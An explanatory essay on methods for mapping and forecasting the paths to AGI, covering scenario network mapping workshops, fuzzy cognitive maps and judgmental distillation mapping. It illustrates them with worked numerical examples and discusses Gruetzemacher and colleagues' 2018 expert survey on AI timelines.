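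A later framework, Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, drops the stages of childhood and proposes testing AI systems on a broad range of cognitive tasks, with test questions kept secret so they cannot leak into training data. Researchers would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults and see where each system falls in the human range. This measures abilities better than the 2009 grid did, but it doesn't show which abilities have to come first.

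### How scenario network mapping works

List designed his method for organisations whose future depends on many connected events. Its basic unit is the event tree, which he adapted from a planning technique of the German aid agency GTZ. The agency's staff drew a social problem as the trunk of a tree, its causes as the roots and its effects as the branches. List replaced the problem with any possible event and laid the tree on its side, so that time runs from left to right. He assumes that every event has more than one cause and that few have only one outcome. An event often requires several conditions at once, as a successful attack requires opportunity, capability and intention.

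An invented example shows how two trees join:

| Tree | Roots | Trunk | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Cheap storage for months of work; a method for finding the relevant part | An AI system with reliable long-term memory | An AI assistant that can follow a laboratory project for a year; a tutor that remembers every lesson |
| Experiments | An AI assistant that can follow a laboratory project for a year; robots that can handle ordinary laboratory equipment | An AI system that runs experiments unsupervised | Faster drug discovery; new safety rules for laboratories |

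The laboratory assistant is a branch of the memory tree and a root of the experiments tree, so the group links the trees there. A path now runs from cheap storage to faster drug discovery, which neither sheet showed alone. If the group thinks unsupervised experiments need both roots, the drawing also shows that better memory won't be enough without the robots.

The note "Robots that can handle ordinary laboratory equipment" still covers a lot of engineering. The group can expand it using what List calls the holonic principle, that every node is a whole made of smaller parts and also a part of something larger. They can make the robots the trunk of a third tree, with roots such as a gripper that doesn't break glassware and software that reads instrument displays. They could also shrink all three trees to a single node in a larger map of science. Gruetzemacher and Paradice think this suits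 technologies that nobody understands well, because the parts may be easier to anticipate than the whole.

A full network takes four half-day workshops with around 20 people. List wants them to come from as many groups with a stake in the subject as possible, and they don't need experience of scenario planning. They first work forward from the present, or from several versions of it if they disagree about how things stand. Then they choose a few broad paths and work backwards from the end of each. Members of a group of service clubs, for example, chose minimal change, a more businesslike organisation, and a return to the clubs' original purpose. Finally, the participants build event trees and add them where they seem most relevant or most likely to cause trouble. The 200 or so events are too many for anyone to take in, so the participants merge them into a few dozen larger scenarios.

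List then has participants ask, for every link, who could make one event lead to the next, how, and why they would want to. The answers form a layer of motives beneath the events, and under it lies a layer of values and worldviews. There are usually fewer motives than links, since one group's motive can drive many events. In List's view, events happen quickly, intentions change more slowly, and the values behind them normally change only with a new generation. After working down through the layers, participants can work back up and often think of further events that the same motives might produce.

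### The version for AGI

Gruetzemacher and Paradice kept the event trees and the four sessions but replaced much of the content. Their map has one layer for technologies and another for milestones, a layout based on an adaptation of List's method for corporate sustainability planning. They recommend 15 to 20 experts, with at least 10 for diversity, and warn that larger groups become slower and more chaotic. The sessions last about 3, 5, 5 and 3 hours and can be held on consecutive half-days. They total about 16 hours per person, or 240 to 320 hours of expert time for a group of 15 to 20.

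In the first session, the experts identify the core technologies behind current AI research and split into a group for each. Every group lists recent milestones on large sticky notes and votes on them with coloured stickers. It then builds an event tree for each of the most important milestones, placing the large note in the middle of a blank sheet, with smaller notes for causes on the left and outcomes on the right. The sheets go up on a wall, and the facilitator helps the experts connect them with ribbon. This gives the experts a shared picture of how AI reached its present state, which the 2009 group never had.

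In the second session, the experts describe different visions of how AGI might arrive, then split into two groups. The forward group starts from the first session's wall and asks which technologies will probably come next. The backward group starts from the visions and asks what would have to exist beforehand. The two groups combine their results and remove duplicates, and the facilitator assigns each technology to a small group, which builds an event tree for it. Gruetzemacher and Paradice highly recommend a second facilitator here because the forward and backward groups work at the same time.

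In the invented example, the forward group might propose long-term memory because it extends existing assistants, while the backward group might propose unsupervised experiments because one vision of AGI is an automated scientist. Neither group has to mention the laboratory assistant that connects these proposals until the trees are side by side.

In the third session, the experts revise their earlier trees and link them, again with the facilitator's guidance. They vote on whole trees and on the small notes within them, using stickers in different colours for high and low priority, and then decide together what to merge or remove. Next they look for gaps between paths and for items that need breaking down, as with the laboratory robots. Groups of three to five build new trees for these, and the facilitator adds the trees to the wall.

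During the fourth session, the experts vote on the new trees and condense the map one last time. To add the milestone layer, groups for each future technology then suggest events that would show progress towards it, and everyone votes on which are most relevant and plausible. For unsupervised experiments, a milestone might be that an AI system completes a six-month project in a laboratory that did not help develop the system. Someone then has to copy the map from the wall into a spreadsheet or draw the network by hand, since no software could do this automatically at the time.

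This version drops the lower layers of List's method. His participants ask who would make each event happen and why, while the AGI experts ask what each technology requires and what it makes possible. The experts' questions may be enough for a researcher comparing designs, but they leave out much that matters for governance, because a technology can be feasible for years before anyone has a reason to pay for it.

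### What has been tried

Gruetzemacher and Paradice held one development workshop with early-career AGI researchers and used it to develop the sessions described above. A large majority of participants found the workshop illuminating and very valuable. The paper contains no map from the workshop, and its only drawing of a network is a generic illustration. It was written to encourage a full workshop with leading experts but does not report one. Gruetzemacher and Paradice recommended more development workshops and said a complete manual would need further research.

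The participants' enthusiasm shows that researchers can complete the process and enjoy it, but not whether the map was any good, which the workshop was not designed to test. A simple check would give two similar groups the same task and compare their maps. If most of the arrows differed, the result would depend more on who took part than on what people know about AI.

In their earlier proposal, Gruetzemacher and Paradice wrote that the best evidence for the new techniques was the failure of the 2009 workshop. That failure does show how hard it is to get a single roadmap from people with different visions of the route to AGI, and a network avoids this problem by giving each vision its own path. But the experts still have to agree on the arrows and, in the third and fourth sessions, on what to leave out. The old dispute over whether perception or language comes first could easily return then.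 No workshop can make up for not knowing how intelligence works, the obstacle that the Foresight Institute's report put first.

### The experts, the facilitator and the votes

Who attends the workshop matters a great deal. The 2009 participants shared a list of requirements for AGI, adapted from John Laird and Robert Wray, which included the requirement that the system should "realize a symbol system". This was natural for people who designed minds out of explicit symbols and rules. Adams and colleagues present deep learning, which has since produced the systems that meet the reading milestone, as one approach among several. The AGI version of the method again calls for AGI experts. Gruetzemacher and Paradice suggest adding well-informed outsiders, but only when an organisation runs the workshop for itself. A workshop of AGI specialists would probably benefit from them just as much.

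The facilitator has more influence than the title suggests, assigning technologies to groups, leading the linking of the trees and guiding decisions about what to remove. When the small groups fill gaps in the third session, the facilitator connects their new trees to the map without asking anyone, because the connections are considered self-evident. This leaves a lot to one person, since the arrows are the main thing the map adds to a list of technologies. Recording who proposed each link and letting the experts challenge it would take little extra time.

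Gruetzemacher and Paradice want the method to reveal blind spots, but voting is in tension with that purpose. They encourage participants to be creative because the votes will always remove irrelevant ideas later. In the last session, however, the facilitator helps the group discard "unnecessary or unpopular" milestones. An idea that most experts have overlooked is likely to be unpopular at first, so the group may discard it too.

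The voting rules in the first session give unusual ideas some protection, because participants may put several stickers on one item. Suppose 15 people have four stickers each and 30 items to choose from, an average of two stickers per item. Two people who care about an unusual idea can give it eight stickers if they use all their votes on it, but only two if they each give it one. Keeping a list of the rejected items would take little effort, and later users could check whether any of them had turned out to be part of the path that events took.

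The finished map has no probabilities or dates. Stickers record how important people think an item is, not how likely, and technologies appear in order from left to right without the number of years between them. List would not regard this as a fault, because he developed the method for a future he considered unpredictable. He also doubted that rigour applies to scenarios, since it implies covering everything. Gruetzemacher and Paradice call the method more rigorous than technology roadmapping, which is true of its procedure but does not show that its maps are accurate. A government deciding whether to prepare for unsupervised AI experiments in three years or in thirty would need to add estimates from elsewhere. Gruetzemacher designed judgmental distillation mapping partly to add such estimates, and it can take a map like this as an input.

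## Fuzzy cognitive maps and judgmental distillation mapping

Researchers attached numbers to causal maps long before anyone tried to map the paths to AGI. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman wrote about "cognitive maps", the mental pictures animals and people have of their surroundings. The political scientist Robert Axelrod borrowed the term in the 1970s for diagrams of what political leaders believe about cause and effect. In the 1980s the engineer Bart Kosko turned those diagrams into fuzzy cognitive maps, which a computer can run. Judgmental distillation mapping (JDM), which Gruetzemacher proposed in 2019, uses the same kind of graph but puts probable dates on its nodes.

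### From beliefs to numbers

In a plain cognitive map, each node is a concept and each arrow has a plus or minus sign. Suppose a minister believes that investment in AI leads to automated research, which leads to restrictive regulation. She also believes that investment funds lobbying, which holds regulation back. Once she has drawn this map, her colleagues can dispute each arrow. But they can't tell from the map whether more investment would bring more regulation overall, because one route raises it and the other lowers it.

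Gruetzemacher says these maps usually have 8 to 24 nodes. He notes that people can produce one quickly in a workshop, which helps when several organisations have to plan together. But he thinks the method lacks rigour and is weak at developing scenarios.

Kosko gave each node a value between 0 and 1 and each arrow a weight between −1 and 1. The maps are "fuzzy" because a concept can be partly present. Panda and Kosko (2024), in *Controlled Causal Hallucinations Can Estimate Phantom Nodes in Multiexpert Mixtures*, state the rule for updating a node, which in plain notation is:

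new value of node j = f(x₁w₁ⱼ + x₂w₂ⱼ + … + xₙwₙⱼ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the current values of the nodes, and w₁ⱼ is the weight of the arrow from node 1 to node j. The function f squashes the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The user chooses starting values and repeats the calculation until the values settle or begin to cycle.

An invented map has three nodes: investment in AI (A), automation of AI research (B) and restrictive regulation (C). The arrow from A to B has a weight of 0.6, the arrow from B to C 0.8, and the arrow from C back to B −0.5. In this map, f leaves sums between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises negative sums to 0 and lowers sums above 1 to 1. No arrow runs into A, so the rule would set it to 0 after one step. The user therefore "clamps" A, holding it at 1 throughout. B and C start at 0.

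| Step | A (investment) | B (automation) | C (regulation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Eventually | 1 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

Automation (B) rises first because investment drives it directly. Regulation (C) rises one step later and then reduces automation to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.36, which in turn lowers regulation. The swings shrink until B = 0.6 − 0.5C and C = 0.8B both hold. Substituting the second equation into the first gives B = 0.6 / 1.4, or about 0.43, so C is about 0.34.

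If the user deletes the arrow from regulation back to automation, B settles at 0.60 and C at 0.48. With these weights, regulation limits automation but does not stop it. Comparisons like this are the main use of the method.

All these numbers are levels on an arbitrary scale, so a value of 0.43 doesn't mean that AI does 43 percent of the research or that anything has a 43 percent chance of happening. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn (2022), in *Systems Mapping*, warn that the output doesn't represent change through time, which is why practitioners call the steps "iterations". A government therefore can't use this map to find out when AI will do most AI research.

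### How far to trust the levels

Barbrook-Johnson and Penn distinguish two ways that people interpret the weights in these maps. In Kosko's original reading, a weight of 0.6 expresses how certain the mapmaker is that investment causes automation. In the other reading, 0.6 is the relative size of the effect. This second reading has become common in workshops because people find it more intuitive. An expert who is certain that investment has a small effect might write 1 under the first reading and 0.1 under the second. According to Barbrook-Johnson and Penn, people often don't say which reading they are using, so a facilitator could easily average the two kinds of number without noticing.

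The choice of squashing function can also change the result. Many modellers use the logistic curve, f(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), instead of a simple cut-off. With that curve and the same weights, the invented map settles at about 0.57 for automation and 0.61 for regulation, so regulation now ranks above automation instead of below it. The usual advice is to ignore the absolute values and compare only the rankings, but here the ranking depends on a technical choice that no expert on AI or regulation made.

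Some users allow nodes to be only on or off. Suppose a node switches on whenever its weighted sum is above zero, and regulation is a little stronger, at −0.7. Automation switches on, regulation follows, automation switches off, regulation lapses, and the cycle starts again. This cycle, which could be mistaken for a prediction of boom and bust, results from the on/off rule. With the original cut-off rule and the same stronger regulation, the values settle at 0.38 and 0.31.

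Kok (2009), in *The potential of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for semi-quantitative scenario development*, calls the selection of weights "arguably one of the weakest points in the approach". He built a map of deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon with twelve drivers, such as new roads, land speculation and demand for crops. To keep it workable, he left out vague factors like consumer behaviour and slow ones like soil degradation, so that the remaining drivers all act on a similar, fairly short timescale. A map of AI would be hard to restrict in this way because a new algorithm can spread in weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build and public attitudes may take longer to change.

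Kok also suggests calibrating a map by adjusting it until its values stabilise, since modellers normally assume that the system is in or near equilibrium. That may be reasonable for a forest under steady pressure, but people study transformative AI because they expect it to upset any existing equilibrium. Tuning an AI map until it stabilises might therefore remove the behaviour that governments need to prepare for.

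Barbrook-Johnson and Penn used the method for years and found that the researcher's assumptions often influenced the results more than the participants' knowledge did. They gradually moved towards analysing the network itself, for example by tracing which factors lie upstream of an outcome. Other practitioners still find the maps useful but expect less from the calculations. *Fuzzy cognitive mapping in participatory research and decision making*, which reviews 25 projects in nine countries, most of them about health, reports that the teams used maps to share views of how change could happen, not to make predictions. *Participatory Development and Analysis of a Fuzzy Cognitive Map* (Penn, Knight and colleagues, 2013) recommends the method where people have detailed local knowledge but no scientific data.

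### A map drawn from an essay about AI

Jetter and Kok (2014), in *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for futures studies*, considered the method highly suitable for studying the future but found that futures researchers had been slow to adopt it. Fuzzy cognitive maps have had some use in international politics. Kosko's first published map, on peace in the Middle East, drew on a 1982 newspaper article by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. Osoba and Kosko (2019) mapped the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a dominant one.

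Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) also used Kissinger's writing to map AI's future. In *The Agentic Leash*, they had language models build fuzzy maps from "ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution", a 2023 essay he wrote with two co-authors. The model first lists every noun and noun phrase. It then keeps those describing something that can rise or fall and has a causal link to another item on the list. Finally, it looks for verbs connecting each pair of remaining concepts and assigns weights, quoting a sentence from the essay as evidence for each arrow.

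Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a 15-node map that settled into a cycle of four steps. In the first, people use generative AI widely and human knowledge grows. In the second, leaders govern more ethically, but new dangers appear. In the third, people trust AI that they don't understand, misinformation spreads and society changes, while better education leads to scientific discoveries. In the fourth, people again use generative AI widely, but without ethical leadership. Panda and colleagues interpret the cycle as a prediction that generative AI will grow in waves. Kissinger and his co-authors never mention such a cycle, but Panda and colleagues argue that the causal claims in their essay imply it.

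The researchers checked the extraction on a single paragraph, about false statements by AI systems. A person drew a map of it with four nodes and five arrows, and Gemini drew one with five nodes and six arrows. Both maps fell into the same two-step cycle on the nodes they shared. This is modest evidence that a language model can replace a person in mapping a short text.

The full essay gave less consistent results. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the same instructions, produced 20 nodes. The combined map had 24, so the two models' maps shared only 11 nodes. It settled into a two-step cycle that alternated between human knowledge and human understanding, instead of the four-step story of waves. The same text and instructions therefore supported different conclusions about the future of AI, depending on the model.

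Even a perfect extraction would show only what the essay implies. It would be an Axelrod map of the beliefs of Kissinger and his co-authors, with calculations added, and would be no more accurate about AI than they were. It could still help an author see that their causal claims together imply something they would reject.

### How judgmental distillation mapping works

The forecasters who run JDM begin by gathering three kinds of material:

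- historical data and statistical forecasts, including the results of "tech mining", which searches patent databases and the internet for signs of which technologies are advancing
- expert judgment, from surveys, interviews or methods such as Delphi and prediction markets
- scenarios, from interviews, an earlier round of JDM, or a scenario network mapping workshop

The forecasters then break this material into pieces that an expert can take in, and write individual questions for each expert. In Gruetzemacher's example, the forecaster shows an expert a chart that extends a past trend and asks whether the extension is reasonable and, if not, what a reasonable trend would be. Later questions might cover economic limits on the trend or other experts' objections. He also suggests asking why AI research should or shouldn't resemble nuclear physics or rocket science. He expects most questions to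 build on qualitative material like this rather than on numbers.

After several rounds of questionnaires and interviews, the forecasters distil the experts' answers into a single map, typically with 6 to 20 technologies, although Gruetzemacher's comparison of methods allows up to 30. A scenario network has 30 to 50 scenarios, so forecasters who start from one may discard more than half of it. They use the experts' answers to decide what to leave out and how to merge the rest.

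The last step is to estimate dates. "First-order" nodes are technologies near or familiar enough for ordinary forecasting methods. Forecasters need a whole probability distribution for each one, such as a 10 percent chance of arrival within two years, 50 percent within four and 90 percent within eight. "Higher-order" nodes are technologies that nobody can usefully forecast directly. Their dates depend on the dates of the first-order nodes and on the causal links that the experts have described.

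Monte Carlo simulation combines these. In each of thousands of runs, a computer draws a random date for every first-order technology from its distribution and follows the arrows to work out a date for each higher-order one. If general-purpose household robots arrive within ten years in 3,000 of 10,000 runs, the forecasters report a 30 percent chance.

Gruetzemacher published an example map that leads from several input technologies, through a next generation of adaptive learning and language understanding, to general intelligence. Histograms show the dates for the two intermediate technologies. The inputs were random, however, so the map shows only that the calculation runs, and he says it is an illustration and not a forecast.

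Gruetzemacher's description leaves out part of the calculation. As in a fuzzy map, the arrows have weights for the strength of each causal relationship, but these weights do not show how long each effect takes. If language understanding contributes 0.6 to general intelligence, running a simulation still requires knowing whether general intelligence can arrive without language understanding and how long the last step takes. Gruetzemacher shared the code for his example, but the paper gives no general rule for turning weights into dates.

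Feedback is also harder to handle in a judgmental distillation map than in a fuzzy cognitive map. Automated research could lead to better chips, and better chips to more automated research. Kosko's rule can update such a loop indefinitely, but a date calculation needs a starting point. The forecasters would have to split the loop into stages, with the first generation of automated research leading to a new chip and that chip leading to the second generation. This works, but each extra generation adds nodes to a map that is supposed to stay small.

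### Needing both technologies or either one

An invented example shows how much depends on the links between technologies. Technology A will arrive in 2, 4 or 6 years, and technology B in 3 or 5 years, with equal chances for each of a technology's possible dates. A third technology builds on A and B and takes one more year.

Suppose first that the third technology needs both A and B, and that their arrival dates are independent. There are six equally likely combinations. The later of the two arrives in year 3, 5, 4, 5, 6 or 6, for an average of 4.83, so the third technology arrives after 5.83 years on average. Each input arrives after 4 years on average, so a forecaster who just added one year would have said 5. That estimate is too early because the third technology has to wait for whichever input arrives later.

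The dates may not be independent. If A and B move together as closely as their distributions allow, they come early together or late together. The average then falls to 5.5 years, because the two delays tend to overlap.

If either technology is enough by itself, only the earlier arrival matters. The average is then 4.17 years if the two arrival dates are independent and 4.5 years if they move together.

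| What the third technology needs | Dates of A and B | Average arrival | Chance within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Independent | 5.83 years | 17% |
| Both | Move together | 5.50 years | 33% |
| Either | Independent | 4.17 years | 67% |
| Either | Move together | 4.50 years | 50% |

The forecasts for A and B are the same in every row. When their dates are independent, the third technology has a 17 percent chance of arriving within four years if it needs both A and B, and a 67 percent chance if it needs either. Making the dates dependent changes the average arrival date by only a third of a year, but it doubles the chance of an early arrival when the third technology needs both. A government preparing for the earliest plausible date would care more about the chance of an early arrival than about the average.

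The effect of dependence grows with the number of inputs. Suppose five technologies are each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. If their arrival times are independent, the first arrives after 1.7 years on average and the last after 8.3. If their arrival times are perfectly correlated, all five arrive together, after five years on average. A technology that needs all five would then come more than three years sooner on average than if they were independent.

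Many of the same factors affect when different AI technologies arrive. A fall in investment or a shortage of chips would delay most of them at once, and automated research could bring most of them forward. Experts should therefore estimate both when technology B will arrive and when it would arrive if technology A came early. JDM as Gruetzemacher describes it has no step for this, though the interviews would be a natural place to ask. Without these conditional estimates, a simulation that draws each date separately treats the dates as independent, and running it more times would not correct the error.

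### The framework around the map

Gruetzemacher designed JDM as the centre of a larger, repeating process, which he calls a holistic forecasting framework. He considers tech mining, indicators of progress, interviews and surveys more or less essential as inputs. The Delphi technique, prediction markets, superforecasting and scenario network mapping are optional. He didn't know which of them would work best for AI, because he had found no study comparing them on technology forecasts.

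Each round of JDM produces a map with dates for planners, along with lessons that help the forecasters choose new forecasting targets and revise old ones in the next round. For example, if the experts disagree about whether language understanding needs a robot body, the next round could include a forecast of how well AI systems without bodies will do on a test of physical common sense.

Gruetzemacher thought these two parts alone would probably satisfy the researchers who had asked for a map. He added planning because JDM deals almost entirely with technology and leaves out politics, society and resources. Planners would use the map to write three or four conventional scenarios in the intuitive-logics style, which suit politicians. They would also build scenario networks, in List's original sense, to explore the political and economic consequences in more detail. A role-playing game would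 train decision makers and help planners refine the scenarios. None of this requires AI experts, who have already given a lot of time to the earlier stages.

Keeping technology and politics apart makes the work easier to divide, but each affects the other. In the invented fuzzy map, automation led to regulation and regulation slowed automation. In the holistic framework, planners receive a technology map that already has dates, then consider how governments might respond. If one of their scenarios includes a strict treaty, the map's dates could be wrong for that scenario. Gruetzemacher suggests that forecasters could also run a separate JDM process for economic and political events while keeping the technology map fixed, but this would have the same problem. The next round could correct the dates, but he proposes a round only about once a year.

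### The cost in experts and staff

JDM needs a large and varied group of experts for nearly the whole process, which Gruetzemacher calls one of the most obvious weaknesses of his approach. Experts may be hard to reach, or they may all come from one organisation and share its assumptions. He admits that sceptics may consider the method unworkable for this reason, but he finds that view extreme. A company or an association of companies could ask its own employees, a well-funded nonprofit could pay for experts' time, and others could offer a gift card or help with the cost of a room at a conference.

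Interactive Cross-Impact Simulation, a commercial method that Gruetzemacher mentions, is a precedent for a large permanent panel. It uses a continuing Delphi study with close to 500 experts to maintain a database of about 100 possible events and 50 trend forecasts. Organising such a panel is therefore possible, but too few leading AI researchers may join one if the compensation is a gift card.

He also calls the reliance on experts one of the method's greatest strengths, since statistical methods alone are inadequate for unprecedented events. This is a good reason to consult experts, but it doesn't show that they can forecast such events accurately. In the same paper he reports that a substantial proportion of AI experts' forecasts are poorly calibrated, meaning, for example, that events they call 80 percent likely happen more or less often than that. He recommends research on calibration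 training, and suggests that early trials of JDM include targets one to three years away so that forecasters can check the results.

Skilled forecasters are the other large expense. Gruetzemacher doubts that many organisations, even those set up to forecast AI, could employ them full time. He suggests hiring experienced forecasters as advisers and giving most of the work to people early in their careers. One forecaster could make a limited map to demonstrate the idea. He gives no budget or estimate of hours, so the method is hard to compare with a simple survey, which would cost far less and also produce dates.

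The facilitator's judgment affects every stage, because the facilitator decides which evidence each expert sees, writes the questions, merges the answers and draws the final map. Gruetzemacher accepts that this leaves considerable room for facilitators' own views and recommends using a team for the best results. A team may catch individual mistakes, but its members will probably have the same employer and have read the same material. As with scenario networks, comparing maps from two separate teams would be a better check.

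Some of this work has become easier since 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested in 2020 that researchers might generate scenarios by analysing the scientific literature and having experts adjust the results, which they expected to be valuable but difficult. Panda and colleagues showed that language models can now draft causal maps from text. A team could draft maps from hundreds of papers and have its experts focus on the arrows where the drafts disagree, though the drafts would still lack anything missing from the papers.

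### When the map lacks the technology that matters

In the invented case with A and B, the third technology needed both and had a 17 percent chance of arriving within four years. Suppose another route, missing from the map, has a 25 percent chance of producing the same technology in year 3. The true chance of arrival within four years is then 37.5 percent, more than twice the forecasters' figure. Running the simulation more times would not reveal the error.

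A missing prerequisite causes the opposite error. If the third technology also needs something that won't exist until year 7, it can't arrive before year 8, and the forecast of 5.83 years is too early. Since a map can omit both routes and prerequisites, its users can't assume that the real dates will be earlier or later than those shown.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice credit much of the progress in language models by 2019 to attention mechanisms, which let a neural network focus on the relevant parts of its input. The crucial advance came in 2017. If the 2009 workshop had managed to draw a map of technologies, the map would very likely have lacked a node for this advance.

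Panda and Kosko call a missing cause a "phantom node" and illustrate it with a map of a dolphin pod's behaviour. The map has five nodes: clustering together, fatigue, rest, a threat such as a shark, and running away. If the threat is left out, the dolphins in the map end up resting forever. Real dolphins would keep resting, clustering and fleeing in turn, so an observer could tell that the map was missing something. Their algorithm estimates the arrows to and from the phantom node by adjusting them until the map reproduces the known behaviour.

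The method needs a known pattern to match. Repeated observation can supply one for dolphins, but nobody has observed a society go through the arrival of transformative AI. Panda and Kosko suggest that the target pattern could instead be an outcome that a policymaker wants. The algorithm would then search for a missing cause that could bring about that outcome. This might be useful, but it wouldn't show that the cause exists.

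Combining maps from several experts helps if at least one of them has thought of the missing technology. The usual way to combine fuzzy maps is to average the weights, entering a zero wherever an expert left out a node. Suppose one expert draws the earlier map of investment, automation and regulation, and another leaves out regulation because it didn't occur to her. Averaging halves both of regulation's arrows, and automation rises from 0.43 to 0.55. Her oversight counts as a judgment that regulation has no effect. If only one of ten experts thought of regulation, its arrows would keep a tenth of their strength. A facilitator can avoid this by showing every expert the full list of nodes before asking for weights.

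*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex systems researchers, who might notice blind spots AI specialists share. Forecasters could also add a node for "some other route" and base its probability on how often past advances came from approaches experts had overlooked. The estimate would be crude, but omitting the node in effect sets its probability to zero.

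The same 2026 review recommends that governments decide in advance which observable events would make them reconsider their plans. Its examples are AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research. These triggers describe what AI can do, not how it works, so they would apply even if the ability came from a technology missing from every map. They give less warning than a correct map would, because the ability already exists by the time a trigger is met.

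## What was carried out between 2018 and 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, Gruetzemacher and his co-authors tried some of the methods that feed into judgmental distillation mapping (JDM). They surveyed AI researchers about AI timelines and ran a Delphi study on how to forecast AI. His dissertation, finished in July 2020, combined this work with the two new mapping methods.

### The 2018 survey

In the summer of 2018, the researchers approached randomly chosen attendees at three conferences. ICML, on machine learning, and IJCAI, on AI in general, ran back to back in Stockholm. The third, in Prague, was a joint conference on human-level AI (HLAI) that included the annual AGI conference. The researchers collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses, 119 from the Stockholm conferences and 45 from Prague. For the statistical analysis, they dropped seven respondents in jobs such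 as sales and journalism, which left 157 experts.

The questionnaire asked about "human tasks", meaning all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, and avoided the terms "transformative AI" and "AGI". A job contains many tasks, so AI might be able to do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. Respondents first estimated what percentage of these tasks AI could feasibly do. The median estimates were 21.5 percent in 2018, 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten.

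They then gave dates for five scenarios. In three of them, AI systems collectively do 50, 90 or 99 percent of human tasks at least as well as a typical person. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, the survey paper, calls these "narrow" scenarios. In the two "broad" scenarios, a single broadly capable system does 90 or 99 percent. For each scenario, respondents gave the number of years until they thought it had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of having happened. The medians were:

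| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow | 5 years | 10 years | 28.5 years |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
| 90% of tasks, broad | 15 years | 32.5 years | 60 years |
| 99% of tasks, narrow | 25 years | 50 years | 99 years |
| 99% of tasks, broad | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |

These numbers don't quite fit the first set of answers, in which the median date for an even chance of AI doing 50 percent of tasks was ten years away. If AI can do 40 percent of tasks after five years and 60 percent after ten, it should pass 50 percent after about seven and a half. Medians of different questions need not line up exactly, but the earlier survey of researchers who had published at two conferences in 2015 had also found signs that people answer differently when asked how likely something is by a given year than when asked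 in what year it will reach a given probability.

Fifteen people gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which the researchers read as "never", and all fifteen did so for both 99 percent scenarios. The researchers left these answers out of the numerical analysis, so the aggregate forecasts are somewhat earlier than they would be if "never" counted as a very late date. A few long forecasts also pull the means far above the medians. For a broad system that does 99 percent of tasks, the median date for an even chance was 50 years away and the mean was 106.

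The strongest pattern was the difference between conferences. After allowing for occupation, region and gender, HLAI attendees expected the 90 and 99 percent scenarios in about half as many years as other respondents, and gave narrower ranges. *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), the journal version of the survey, reports that HLAI attendees' median for an even chance of the 90 percent scenario was 15 years, against 25 for the whole sample. People who choose to work on human-level AI may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought it was close. The survey can't separate these explanations. Conference, occupation, region and gender together accounted for only 6 to 16 percent of the variation in the median forecasts, so most of the disagreement was between people with similar backgrounds.

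The two versions of the paper also differ on the survey's estimate of when AI could do 99 percent of tasks. In the abstract of the journal version, Gruetzemacher and his co-authors give 15 years as the median for a 10 percent chance. The first version gives 25 years for narrow systems and 30 for a broad one, and its 15-year figure is for a broad system that could do 90 percent of tasks.

The comparison between narrow and broad systems is of limited use for scenario mapping because it does not show which route the experts expected. The "narrow" questions covered what AI systems could do collectively and did not exclude broad ones. A single system that does 90 percent of tasks would therefore satisfy both 90 percent scenarios, so the narrow scenario could never come later than the broad one. Someone who thought that specialised systems would achieve little and that one general system would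 do everything could consistently have given the same date for both. The survey gave dates for levels of automation but did not cover what would lead to them.

### Questions meant to test the forecasters

Gruetzemacher described this as the first expert survey on AI timelines to include calibration questions, whose answers would become known soon enough to show how good each respondent was at forecasting. Two were about the probability that level-four self-driving cars (no driver needed under limited conditions) would be available by the end of 2019, and level-five cars (no driver needed anywhere) by the end of 2021. A third was about the quality of DeepMind's milestones. In Stockholm, the last question was whether OpenAI's system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, and in Prague it was whether faked videos would affect the coming American elections.

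Some of the answers were still unknown when the researchers wrote the paper, so they used a shortcut they called naive calibration. They flagged the 41 of the 157 experts who had answered 0 or 100 percent to any of the four questions, assuming that nobody without inside information should be certain about the future. Adding the flag to the statistical model improved its fit for the most extreme scenario, but the researchers judged the overall results inconclusive.

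This survey was the basis for Gruetzemacher's 2019 statement that many AI experts' forecasts are poorly calibrated, but the evidence doesn't fully support that statement. About a quarter of the experts claimed certainty at least once, which is a bad habit but doesn't make their forecasts wrong. For example, level-five cars did not arrive by the end of 2021, so an expert who gave them no chance was closer to the truth than one who gave them a 20 percent chance, yet the shortcut flagged only the first expert.

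The researchers also showed respondents Amodei and Hernandez's trend in training computation, which was doubling every 3.5 months. The combined forecast gave the trend a better than 75 percent chance of continuing for ten years. Ten years of doubling at that pace would multiply the computation by about 20 billion, and even five years would multiply it by about 145,000. Training runs kept growing quickly after 2018, but far more slowly than that. It seems unlikely that most respondents had worked out how much growth the forecast implied.

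### Was it 40 percent by 2023?

The five-year estimate was for the summer of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. By then AI could draft letters, translate, summarise documents and write short programs about as well as many of the people paid to do so, but it could not clean a hotel room or dress a wound. Whether this amounts to 40 percent of human tasks depends mostly on how one counts tasks.

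There is no agreed list of all the unique tasks that people are paid to do, and the survey did not provide one. Tasks also differ greatly in how much time they take. Suppose AI can do 400 of the 1,000 tasks on a list, but those 400 take up only 15 percent of the hours that people work. A forecast of 40 percent would be right by number of tasks but far too high by hours. Splitting "writes reports" into ten kinds of report would also change the percentage of tasks AI can do, even if its abilities stayed the same.

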